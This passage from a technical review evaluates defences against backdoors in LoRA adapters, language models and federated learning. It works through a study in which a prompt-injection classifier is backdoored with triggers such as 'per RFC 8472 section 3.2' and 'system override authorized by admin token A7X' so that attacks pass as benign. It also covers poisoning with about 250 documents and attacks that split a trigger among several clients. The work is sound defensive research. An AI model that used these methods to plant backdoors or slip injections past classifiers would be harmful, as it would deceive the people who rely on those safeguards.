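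Honest providers complicate this test because they choose their own temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), repetition penalties and default instructions. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when thresholds were set to allow for such choices, versions of the two tests above had no power to detect a service that replaced 10% of its answers, given 200 requests. The paper's method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts individual answers to which the trusted copy still assigns very low probability. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time and detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected substitution by an earlier release of the same model.

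Passing any of these tests is weak evidence about how a model behaves on triggered prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service because the test covers only the answers sampled. Where possible, a defender should therefore run both the weight test and the output test on the same local copy, and treat a hosted service as a separate model that needs its own tests.

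### Flagging on either alarm, on both, or in stages

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are backdoored. A weight test catches 85% of the backdoored adapters and an output test catches 80%. Each test wrongly flags 1% of the clean adapters, and their errors are independent.

If the repository flags an adapter whenever either test raises an alarm, a poisoned adapter escapes only when both tests miss it:

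recall = 1 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 97%  
false positive rate = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

If the repository requires both alarms, the corresponding figures are

recall = 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%  
false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

| Rule | Poisoned adapters flagged (of 10) | Clean adapters flagged (of 9,990) | Share of flagged adapters that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight test alone | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
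| Output test alone | 8.0 | 100 | 7% |
| Either alarm | 9.7 | 199 | 5% |
| Both alarms | 6.8 | 1 | 87% |

Switching from the "both" rule to the "either" rule catches 2.9 more poisoned adapters and raises 198 more false alarms, or about 68 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if missing a backdoor is more than 68 times as bad as investigating a clean adapter. A bank choosing an adapter for its payment system would probably accept the extra false alarms, but a volunteer-run repository might not.

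The "either" rule beats a single test partly because it flags more adapters. A fairer comparison would be to tighten both thresholds until the rule wrongly flagged 1% of clean adapters, then check whether it still caught more than 85% of the poisoned ones.

The repository can also treat adapters flagged by one test differently from those flagged by both. In this example, both tests flag about eight adapters, nearly all of them poisoned, and the repository could block these immediately. Another 201 adapters are flagged by only one test, and about three of those are poisoned. Blocking all 201 would be unfair to most of their publishers, but they are few enough to check with a slower test or a human reviewer.

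Screening in stages saves computation under the "both" rule. If the repository runs the quick weight test on every adapter and the output test only on adapters that the weight test flags, it reaches the same decisions but runs the output test on about 108 adapters instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 18 hours instead of nearly 1,700. Staging saves little under the "either" rule, because the repository would still have to run the output test on the 9,892 adapters that passed the weight test.

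The drawback of testing in stages is that a poisoned adapter that passes the first test is never tested again. A defender can reduce this risk by setting a looser threshold for the first test than if it were used alone. If a looser weight test caught 98% of poisoned adapters and flagged 10% of clean ones, about 1,009 adapters would go on to the output test. The final recall would rise from 68% to 78%, with about ten false alarms instead of one.

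All these figures depend on how common poisoned adapters are. Five malicious models in 3.3 million is the rate for the kinds of malware Düzgün looked for, and nobody knows the rate for backdoors in weights. If it were similar, applying the "either" rule to the whole site would flag about 65,000 clean models and find about five bad ones. Requiring both alarms would still flag about 330 clean models and find three or four bad ones.

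### When both tests make the same mistakes

The errors of two tests are unlikely to be independent. A weak backdoor, planted with few poisoned examples, may change the weights only slightly and respond to few test prompts, so both tests may miss it. An unusual but benign training recipe could cause both tests to flag a clean adapter.

If ρ is the correlation between the two tests' misses, the chance that both miss a poisoned adapter is

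0.15 × 0.20 + ρ × √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.80)

With ρ = 0 this is 3%, and with ρ = 0.5 it is about 10%. The same formula applies to false alarms, with an error rate of 0.01 for each test.

| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either alarm | 97% | 90% | 199 | 149 |
| Both alarms | 68% | 75% | 1 | 50 |

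Correlated misses remove more than half of the recall that the output test added to the weight test's 85%. If the output test misses every adapter that the weight test misses, the "either" rule's recall is still 85%, and the output test adds only false alarms.

Correlation has a proportionally larger effect on the "both" rule, raising its false alarms from 1 to 50. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise them to about 11. A rate as low as 0.01% is also very hard to check directly, because a defender would need to test about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Anyone who reports such a rate from a smaller sample has probably multiplied two tests' error rates, which assumes the tests are independent.

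The correlations that matter are those between the tests' scores among poisoned adapters and among clean ones, measured separately. If a researcher pools all the adapters, two good tests will appear correlated just because both give poisoned adapters higher scores.

### An experiment with both kinds of test

Travis Lelle's May 2026 study, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compares a weight test and an output test on the same adapters. The defender has the adapter, the base model and a description of the adapter's task, but not the training data or the trigger.

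The task is to label prompts as "injection" or "benign". An injection is text meant to make a language model ignore its instructions, and developers use classifiers like this one to protect other systems. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 546 examples. To plant a backdoor, he put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of some of the injection examples, labelled them benign and added them to the training set. RFCs are numbered documents about how the internet works, so the trigger looks like a routine technical citation, but anyone who knows it can use it to get an attack past the classifier.

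With 10 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on about 2% of triggered injections, and with 25 it worked on all of them. Accuracy without the trigger was about 96% in both cases. Between 10 and 25 poisoned examples, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of training and which examples Lelle poisoned. The main comparison uses four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Average attack success rises from 31% to 94% across that range, so the set includes many weak backdoors.

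The output test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter calls the injections benign. The phrases are the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. Lelle computes the mean of these rates across all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and the mean. One adapter with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 53% and a mean of 9%, so its gap was 44 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the backdoor responds to one phrase, while a high mean suggests that it responds to many.

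Lelle describes this test as needing no knowledge of the attacker's target. But the test counts only injections labelled benign, which assumes that an attacker would want that mistake. The assumption is reasonable for a security classifier, but a defender testing a general chatbot would have no equally obvious mistake to count.

A real defender would not have the trigger, so Lelle repeated the calculation with two smaller sets of phrases. The threshold in each case is the highest score of any clean adapter.

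| Test phrases | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap (of 30) | Poisoned adapters caught by the mean (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 | 26 |

Removing the trigger made no difference because the backdoor responded to RFC citations in general. In one adapter with 25 poisoned examples, new RFC citations activated the backdoor 92% of the time, while citations of other authorities in the same format activated it 20% of the time. When the phrases included no RFC citations, the AUC fell to between 0.91 and 0.93. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

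The weight test examines the adapter's weights without running the model. An adapter of this kind changes 196 matrices, and for each one Lelle calculates the overall size of BA, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The test statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. Poisoning enlarged the changes to the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, by about 2% to 3%, and those to the attention matrices by about 1%. The feed-forward changes were already larger on average, so this made the sizes more uneven. The clean adapters had standard deviations between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. These ranges don't overlap, so the AUC was 1.000. Computing the statistic took less than a second per adapter.

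Lelle also tested which of these matrices the backdoor depended on. He ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered injections and replaced some of its intermediate results with those of a clean adapter. When he did this for the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21, attack success fell from 73% to 3%. Yet poisoning had increased the weight changes in that type of matrix less than in the other two feed-forward types. The largest weight change is therefore a poor guide to which matrix needs repair. The experiment used only one pair of adapters. It also requires triggered inputs, so a defender could run it only after an output test had found a trigger.

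### What the weight test added

The weight test and the gap had a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 34 adapters, where 1 would mean they ranked the adapters identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Lelle takes this as a sign that the tests are only partly redundant. However, the correlation covers clean and poisoned adapters together and uses the set of phrases that included other RFC citations, with which the output test missed nothing. It is therefore little evidence of whether the two tests miss the same adapters.

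The list of misses is more informative. Lelle names six poisoned adapters that the output test missed when the phrases included no RFC citation, and the weight test flagged all six. This is the main evidence for combining the tests. But of the two output statistics, the gap alone missed five adapters and the mean alone missed four, so the six must be every adapter that at least one statistic missed, and only three were missed by both. A defender who already used both statistics would have gained three detections from the weight test.

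Only the output test gained recall from the combination, because the weight test caught all 30 poisoned adapters by itself. These adapters can therefore show that a weight test helps a defender whose test phrases miss the trigger, but they cannot show that two imperfect tests each catch what the other misses.

Lelle's combined rule flags an adapter if the gap exceeds 0.025 or the weight statistic exceeds 1.052 × 10⁻⁴. He reports an AUC of 1.000 for this rule with any set of phrases. But 0.025 is the threshold for the set that includes RFC citations. With the smaller set, one clean adapter had a gap of 0.028, so the 0.025 threshold would flag at least one of the four clean adapters. Raising the threshold to 0.028 would fix this without losing any detections, because the weight test alone detects every backdoored adapter.

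A bigger problem is that Lelle tested only four clean adapters. Zero false alarms in four tests is compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as 53% (one-sided 95% bound). Even that bound is optimistic, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the same four adapters, which made a false alarm impossible. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. Under a rule that flags an adapter if it exceeds either of two such thresholds, the chance of a false alarm would be between 20% and 40%. In a repository with 10,000 clean adapters, that rule would produce at least 2,000 false alarms on average.

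In one of Lelle's later experiments, for example, a clean adapter that he trained as a control had a gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold. That experiment used 45 phrases instead of 21, which makes a high rate on one of them more likely by chance, so a defender who adds phrases should also recalibrate the threshold. To show that a false positive rate is below 1%, a defender would need to test about 300 clean adapters that weren't used to set the threshold and get no false alarms.

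The separation in the weight test is also narrower than Lelle suggests. He describes the gap between the clean and poisoned adapters as about ten times the spread of the clean ones. In the reported ranges, the gap is 0.010 and the clean spread is 0.028, so the gap is only about a third of the spread. One more clean adapter slightly above the others could close the gap.

Lelle reports that the weight test caught the six adapters by margins of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.81 × 10⁻⁵ over the highest clean value. The upper figure cannot be right, since no poisoned adapter was more than 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ above that value. It may be a misprint for 3.81 × 10⁻⁶. The lower figure matches the margin of the lowest-scoring of all 30 poisoned adapters. So the adapter that came closest to escaping the weight test had also escaped at least part of the output test. If the highest clean value had been 1% higher, the weight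 test would have missed that adapter too.

The weight test may also be detecting something other than backdoors. Lelle reports weight statistics for two other adapters, trained with three and five poisoned examples. Their triggers never worked, yet both scored above the clean range, and the one with five scored higher than the average adapter with 20. Repository operators who want to know whether someone tampered with the training data might welcome these alarms. But a few odd examples of any kind could also raise the statistic. Training clean adapters with a few harmless mislabelled examples would help settle this.

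### Larger models, other ranks and other triggers

Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The larger model was easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples, average attack success was 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller model. The output test worked with its threshold unchanged. One clean adapter had a gap of 0.016, and six poisoned ones had gaps from 0.38 to 0.85. This is a wide margin, but all the test phrases came from the set with other RFC citations, and a single clean adapter provides very little evidence about false alarms.

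The weight test's AUC fell from 1.000 on the smaller model to 0.65 on the larger one, which was tested with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached only 0.70. On the larger model, the random seed mattered more than the poisoning. Adapters trained with the same seed differed by at most 0.27 × 10⁻⁵ across all numbers of poisoned examples, while adapters with the same number of poisoned examples but different seeds differed by up to 0.64 × 10⁻⁵. The average shift due to poisoning was about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but about a quarter of it on the larger one.

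On this larger model, Lelle found that the weight test detected nothing that the output test missed. Keeping it in an "either" rule would still add false alarms, so a defender should drop such a test. Lelle recommends relying on the output test and recalibrating any weight test for each base model, though a usable threshold may not exist.

On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the original output thresholds correctly classified one clean and three poisoned adapters. This model had learned a different trigger, even though the training examples were the same. It responded to the word "per" at the start of a prompt and largely ignored "RFC". Even the meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the two strongest backdoors at least 85% of the time, apparently because the tokenizer splits off "per" as the first token. The phrases without RFC citations worked well here by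 luck, since several began with "per".

The weight statistic from the Qwen experiments failed on Llama, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the weight changes perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, an irrelevant statistic has a one in 20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones higher, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. This result needs to be tested on more adapters before anyone relies on it.

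The weight test's threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. On the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, again with three of each. But the rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Adapters usually come with a settings file that includes the rank, so a defender can choose the right threshold if someone has calibrated one for that rank.

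The hardest case for the output test was a longer trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". After 25 poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average. Close variants of the phrase also activated the backdoor, but almost nothing else did. When the test phrases included none of these variants, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029. The mean worked slightly better. It was above the old threshold for two of the three poisoned adapters and level with it for the third.

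A weight test would be most valuable in this situation, but Lelle does not report weight statistics for these adapters. He also did not test the 7-billion-parameter model with phrases unrelated to the trigger, a case in which both tests might fail. The study therefore does not show how well the combination performs when the output test has almost no signal.

Searching for phrases could reduce the dependence on a fixed list. In a small trial, Lelle started with 64 random phrases and changed them one token at a time to find ones that pushed injections towards "benign". This perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle calls the poisoned adapters fully effective, but says they were trained with 15 poisoned examples, a number that gave an average success rate of only 31% in the main experiment. The trial also used only the RFC trigger.

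In the same trial, an established method called STRIP ranked all three clean adapters as more suspicious than any poisoned one, for an AUC of 0. STRIP adds unrelated text to an input and treats unusually confident answers as suspicious, but here the clean adapters were the more confident ones. A defender who added STRIP to an "either" rule without checking it on known examples would have gained only false alarms.

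### Size against concentration

Lelle's results seem to contradict those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Their singular-value detector looks for weight changes concentrated in a few directions, and they found the overall size of the changes nearly useless by itself. Lelle found that size statistics worked best on the small Qwen model, while several measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Based on the data, he decisively rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as a few dominant directions.

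That conclusion is too strong, because one of Lelle's own measures, the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward matrices, had an AUC of 0.92. Entropy was lower in poisoned adapters, so their weight changes were more concentrated, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected. Lelle also averaged most statistics over many layers, which could hide a strong signal in one of them, whereas the singular-value detector examines a single layer.

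The choice of clean adapters may explain why the studies got different results for size. All of Lelle's came from one dataset and one training recipe, so a difference of 1% was visible. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a mix of tasks, which probably changes the overall size by far more than a few poisoned examples do. A size test might work well for a company that trains many adapters for one task and can calibrate with its own clean ones. A public repository receives adapters for thousands of tasks, so a size threshold there would probably flag unusual tasks more often than backdoors.

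## Checking updates when part of the training pipeline is visible

A finished adapter contains only indirect traces of its training data. Some defenders can also see part of the training process, such as a sample of the data, the weight changes that participants send to a server, or the checkpoints that a developer saved.

### Finding a poisoned document in a sample

A developer might let an auditor read a random sample of the training data. The chance that the sample contains any poison depends on how many poisoned documents are in the whole dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large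 model would be a huge number of documents.

If each document has a probability s of entering the sample, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n poisoned documents is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the training data contains 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% sample will include at least one of them 92% of the time, and a 0.1% sample 22% of the time.

Recognising that document is much harder. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the full dataset has 260 million documents, a 1% sample has 2.6 million, of which two or three are poisoned. A test that wrongly flags just 0.1% of clean documents would produce 2,600 false alarms.

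The auditor also has to know what poisoned documents look like. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, they ended in hundreds of random tokens, which a simple quality filter could catch. A tutorial that teaches a model to write insecure code after a certain phrase might look like any other tutorial. An auditor could search for phrases that recur across documents, but a 1% sample includes three or more of the 250 poisoned documents only 46% of the time, and many harmless phrases recur far more often than the trigger phrase.

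Training a small model on the sample and inspecting that model is unlikely to help either. Even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor in these experiments, so two or three would probably have no detectable effect. Methods that rely on how a model learns from poisoned documents need most of the dataset.

### Separating suspicious images with CLIP

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, assume that the defender has the whole dataset and can train on it. Their method uses CLIP, a public model that scores how well a caption fits an image and can therefore classify images without training for the task. For each image x with label y, the method computes two scores:

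S_CLIP = −log p_CLIP(y | x)  
S_model = −log p_model(y | x)

The second score comes from a model the defender trained on the suspect data for five passes. A high S_CLIP suggests a false label. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck" and CLIP gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, S_CLIP is 4.6. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.1.

CLIP finds no mismatch between image and label in a clean-label attack, because every label is correct. The second score helps because a model learns a trigger quickly and becomes unusually confident about images that contain it. After five passes, a triggered image might have a probability of 0.99 and a score of 0.01, while a typical image has a probability of 0.7 and a score of 0.36.

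The method ranks all the images on both scores. It marks an image as suspicious if it is in the highest 10% for S_CLIP or the lowest 10% for S_model, and as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% for S_CLIP nor the lowest 20% for S_model. This puts about 70% of the images in the clean group. The defender then retrains the model to keep what it learned from the clean group and unlearn what it learned from the suspicious one.

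Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Splitting the data took about a minute once the suspect model was ready. Xu and colleagues also gave the clean group to four older repair methods that normally need trusted data. Three of the four weakened the backdoor more with the clean group than with a trusted set of 5% of the data, although the clean group was many times larger.

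These results measure the retrained model, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the method sorts the images. Because the cutoffs are percentages, the method always marks between 10% and 20% of the images as suspicious, even in a dataset with no poison, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether a dataset is poisoned. In most of the tests 5% of the images were poisoned, so at least half of the suspicious group must have been clean. These false positives do little harm to a defender with data to spare, but because of them the method's results would be poor grounds for accusing a supplier.

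The method also depends on CLIP being able to classify the defender's images to some degree. In tests on 17 datasets, the clearest failure was on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where one attack still worked every time after the defence. CLIP was right on 13.4% of these images, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The defence still worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the researchers added noise that cut CLIP's accuracy to 11.6%. This may be because 11.6% is still more than ten times the accuracy expected from guessing among 100 classes. A defender with specialised medical or industrial images should therefore compare CLIP's accuracy with chance before relying on the split.

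The method also does not solve the problem of 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale dataset. Pre-training text has no labels to check, and marking even 10% of 260 million documents as suspicious would leave 26 million to review or discard.

### Comparing updates by direction and size

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client i trains on its own data and returns an update uᵢ, the change in the weights. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

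w_new = w_old + (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

The data never leaves the clients, so the server has to look for poisoning in the update each client sends. Real updates contain millions of numbers, but the table uses three to show how this works. The first number is progress on the shared task, the second is progress towards a backdoor, and the third reflects peculiarities of the client's own data. The cosine is 1 when an update points in the typical direction, (1, 0, 0), and 0 when it is perpendicular to that direction.

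| Client | Update | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.0, 0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest | (0.9, 0, −0.1) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Honest, with unusual data | (0.5, 0, 0.9) | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| Malicious | (1.0, 3.0, 0) | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Malicious, disguised | (0.95, 0.3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A limit on either length or direction would catch the first malicious update. But a direction limit strict enough to be useful might also exclude the honest client with unusual data, perhaps a children's hospital among general hospitals. The model would then be worse for the patients that the other clients' data doesn't cover.

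The disguised update passes both checks, but if ten clients contribute to a round, it moves the merged model 0.03 towards the backdoor instead of 0.3. The attacker then needs ten times as many rounds or ten times as many clients.

### Triggers split among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can also give each one a different piece of the trigger. This should weaken defences that look for similar updates, such as FoolsGold (2020). FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar, on the theory that honest clients have different data while colluding ones push in the same direction. Suppose two attackers both use the whole trigger and send (1, 2, 0). The cosine between their updates is 1, so FoolsGold reduces their influence. If they instead use one piece each, and the last two numbers stand for those pieces, they might send (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0,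 2). The cosine is then only 0.2, so the updates no longer look like copies.

Each of them still differs from the honest direction (cosine 0.45), so a defence that compares clients with the honest majority should catch split triggers about as well as whole ones.

Experiments on images support this. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same number of attackers. They made that comparison in 875 training runs and concluded that most of the reported advantage of distributed attacks came from having more attackers. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, four of them malicious.

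| Defence | Malicious updates admitted: whole trigger | Malicious updates admitted: split trigger | Attack success: whole trigger | Attack success: split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| FLAME | 22% | 17% | 28% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 64% | 58% | 21% | 7% |
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 100% | 71% | 61% |

Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are closest to others. FLAME groups updates by direction, then limits their size and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, and gives less weight to those that point in a different direction. This weighting lets it accept most of the malicious updates and still keep attack success at 21% or less. Limiting size and adding noise without comparing directions did little to stop attacks, at least at noise levels that preserved the model's accuracy.

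Splitting the trigger changed what the model learned. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Defenders therefore have more chances to find a working trigger, but they also need to test the pieces when checking a repair. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used this type of attack as a benchmark, and none tested the pieces.

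They also warn that colluding clients can coordinate their updates so that each update looks ordinary but their sum still contains the backdoor. The server then has to examine the merged model.

### Backdoors in graph networks

The results above are for image patches, and graph networks may behave differently. A graph network computes a vector for each node, such as an atom in a molecule or an account in a payment network. In each layer it combines the node's vector with those of its neighbours, which Yang and colleagues write as

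h_v(next) = σ(W · φ(h_v, {h_u : u is a neighbour of v}))

Here φ combines the vectors (for example, by averaging them), W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After K layers, a node's vector depends on everything up to K steps away. A trigger made of a few specially connected nodes can therefore affect all the nodes within K steps, and through them the classification of the whole graph.

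Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, explain why pieces of a graph trigger should produce especially dissimilar updates. Attackers who split an image trigger put the pieces in fixed positions, close together. A graph has no fixed positions, so each attacker inserts a different subgraph at randomly chosen nodes and changes the graph's structure in a different way. FoolsGold had little effect on either split or whole triggers when the researchers tested it on three graph datasets.

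Most of these tests had only five clients, two or three of them malicious, so there were few honest updates to compare with. With 100 clients, up to 20 of them malicious, the split-trigger attack succeeded at most about 20% of the time even without a defence. The study is therefore good evidence against FoolsGold in small groups but weak evidence about large ones. Lian and colleagues did not test graph triggers, so it is unclear how much splitting itself helps an attacker who uses them.

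A defender who cannot trust the updates can limit the effect of any trigger. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, divide each graph into subgraphs that share no nodes or edges. The model classifies each subgraph, and the majority vote determines the label of the whole graph. A trigger of limited size can change only a limited number of votes. For example, if the model classifies 21 of 30 subgraphs as "safe" and a trigger can change at most five votes, "safe" still wins by at least 16 to 14.

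This guarantee holds whatever the trigger's shape or location, and the defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor. The accuracy guaranteed against any trigger that altered up to 20 nodes and edges was close to the model's normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. A vote can only work if the subgraphs contain enough information to classify. For example, if a molecule's toxicity depends on its overall shape, small fragments may not show it.

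### Secure aggregation and client feedback

An update can reveal a client's private data, so many federated systems hide individual updates from the server. With secure aggregation, the server learns only their sum. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 4. The secret numbers are 20 for the first and second clients, 11 for the first and third, and 7 for the second and third. The clients send

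3 + 20 + 11 = 34  
5 − 20 + 7 = −8  
4 − 11 − 7 = −14

The sum is 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4, but none of the three messages reveals its client's update. The server can no longer compare the clients' updates, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise a malicious one.

The server can still examine the merged model. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients test it. After each round, the server sends the new model and the last 21 accepted versions to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client measures on its own data how often each version confuses each class with others, and how these error rates changed from one version to the next. If the latest change is unusual compared with earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

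The clients don't know the trigger, so the test relies on a side effect. Planting a backdoor in one round tends to disturb the error rates for a few classes. An attacker could try to avoid this disturbance, but would have to do so on other clients' data, which the attacker can't see.

The number of votes required to reject a model, q, has to allow for malicious voters. If three of the ten clients are malicious, q must be at least 4, or they could block every honest round. It can be at most 7, or the seven honest clients could not reject a poisoned model on their own. If only five of the honest clients have data that shows the disturbance, and one honest client is likely to raise a false alarm, q must be 5.

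On CIFAR-10, with q = 5, client voting caught every poisoned round and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. When the server ran the same test alone on its small dataset, it also caught every poisoned round, but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean ones. The clients' varied data is therefore an advantage. A false alarm does much less harm here than it does in screening models or requests, because the system loses only one round of training.

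The detection rate is less certain. Each setting included at most 15 poisoned rounds, so the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Detection also depended on the number of earlier versions used for comparison. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, the check missed every attack with about ten earlier versions and caught them all with about 20. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results. When attackers tuned their updates to pass the same check on their own data, client voting missed about 11% of attacks in one setting and none in the other two.

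In all these tests, one client tried to plant the whole backdoor in a single round. An attacker who spread the backdoor over many rounds would change the model less in each one, and each accepted round would become part of the history that clients use to judge the next. Comparing the latest model with a much older version might reveal the accumulated drift, but honest training also changes a model over many rounds.

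CrowdGuard, a later method included in Lian and colleagues' review, adds an internal check to the output test. Clients examine the behaviour of hidden neurons as well as outputs, and secure hardware protects the process. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) applies detection by neighbouring participants to decentralised learning, where there is no central server to count votes.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

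These comparisons all assume that most clients have clean data. That assumption may be wrong when companies jointly fine-tune a language model on conversations and other text collected from users. An attacker who posts poisoned text publicly can reach many honest companies at once. In the vector example, every client might then send (0.95, 0.3, 0). No update would stand out, and the merged model would move the full 0.3 towards the backdoor in each round.

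*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested defences in this situation with ten clients. Krum, which selects updates close to their neighbours, and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but both failed when more than half did. The abstract calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective, which is a broader claim than these results support. A server could still use these filters if there were good reason to believe that most clients' data was clean, but it usually cannot check this.

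The same study measured how strongly each merged update Δ pointed towards the backdoor:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the part of Δ along the backdoor direction)² / (length of the rest)²

For (0.95, 0.3, 0), the ratio is 0.09 / 0.90, or 0.1. To estimate the backdoor direction, the researchers subtracted the average update of clean clients from that of affected ones. A real server could not do this without already knowing which clients were affected, but the ratio still shows when updates are most informative. It rose quickly early in training, peaked, then declined, because a model changes little in response to the backdoor once it has learned it. Checks that start late may find nothing unusual even though the backdoor is fully in place.

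In this situation, the clients are in a better position to find the poison because they hold the data. But one client may have too few examples to recognise a pattern, or so many poisoned ones that they look normal. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, let clients help one another without sharing their examples. The method runs once, before training:

1. Each client computes how each of its training examples would change one small matrix in the model's last layer. It converts these changes into frequencies, in which poisoned examples tend to stand out because they all teach the same response.
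2. The client sorts its examples into clusters and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
3. The server clusters these averages, takes the largest group and sends its centre to every client.
4. Each client adds this centre to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the examples that fall in the same cluster as the centre.

The last step can correct a client whose data is mostly poisoned. The client's largest cluster is the poisoned one, but the centre it receives from the server falls among its clean examples.

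The main tests had 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and combined four question-answering datasets with four types of trigger. The method found all the poisoned examples in 14 of the 16 combinations, and 92% and 99.4% in the other two. With the method, the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations. It stayed above 90% in 12 combinations with Krum and in 13 with FreqFed. In the combination where the method found 92% of the poisoned examples, about a quarter of the examples it discarded were clean, or about 3% of all the clean data. When nothing was poisoned, the method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

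The method still requires the largest group of clients to have mostly clean data. In one test, 40% of clients met this condition, and two attackers had each poisoned most of the data on a different 30%. The clean clients formed the largest group, and recall was 99%. If a single attacker had poisoned the other 60% in the same way, the poisoned clients would presumably have formed the largest group, and clients would have kept the poisoned data and discarded the clean data. Zhao and colleagues confirm that the defence fails when most of the data on every client is poisoned.

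Their test against an informed attacker shows little about how the defence would handle a varied backdoor that works. The attacker linked one trigger to four different responses to make the poisoned examples less alike, and recall fell to 62%, but this backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. In the main tests, every attack added the same sentence with a malicious link. A backdoor that stops the model from refusing requests would produce more varied answers, which might not cluster as tightly.

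The server also has to see each client's average separately to cluster them. Secure aggregation would hide these averages, so clients would have to reveal some information about their data that secure aggregation normally protects.

### Comparing successive checkpoints

A developer who saves checkpoints during training can compare each one with the previous one, much as BaFFLe's clients do. The change in weights between two checkpoints reflects only the training done between them. If no training took place, the files should be identical, and any difference is evidence of a direct edit or a storage error.

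Once the defender has a string that activates a backdoor, checkpoints can also help show when the backdoor appeared. With 32 checkpoints, the defender can find the first affected one in five tests by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range, provided that the backdoor persists once it appears. The defender can then concentrate on the data used between that checkpoint and the one before it.

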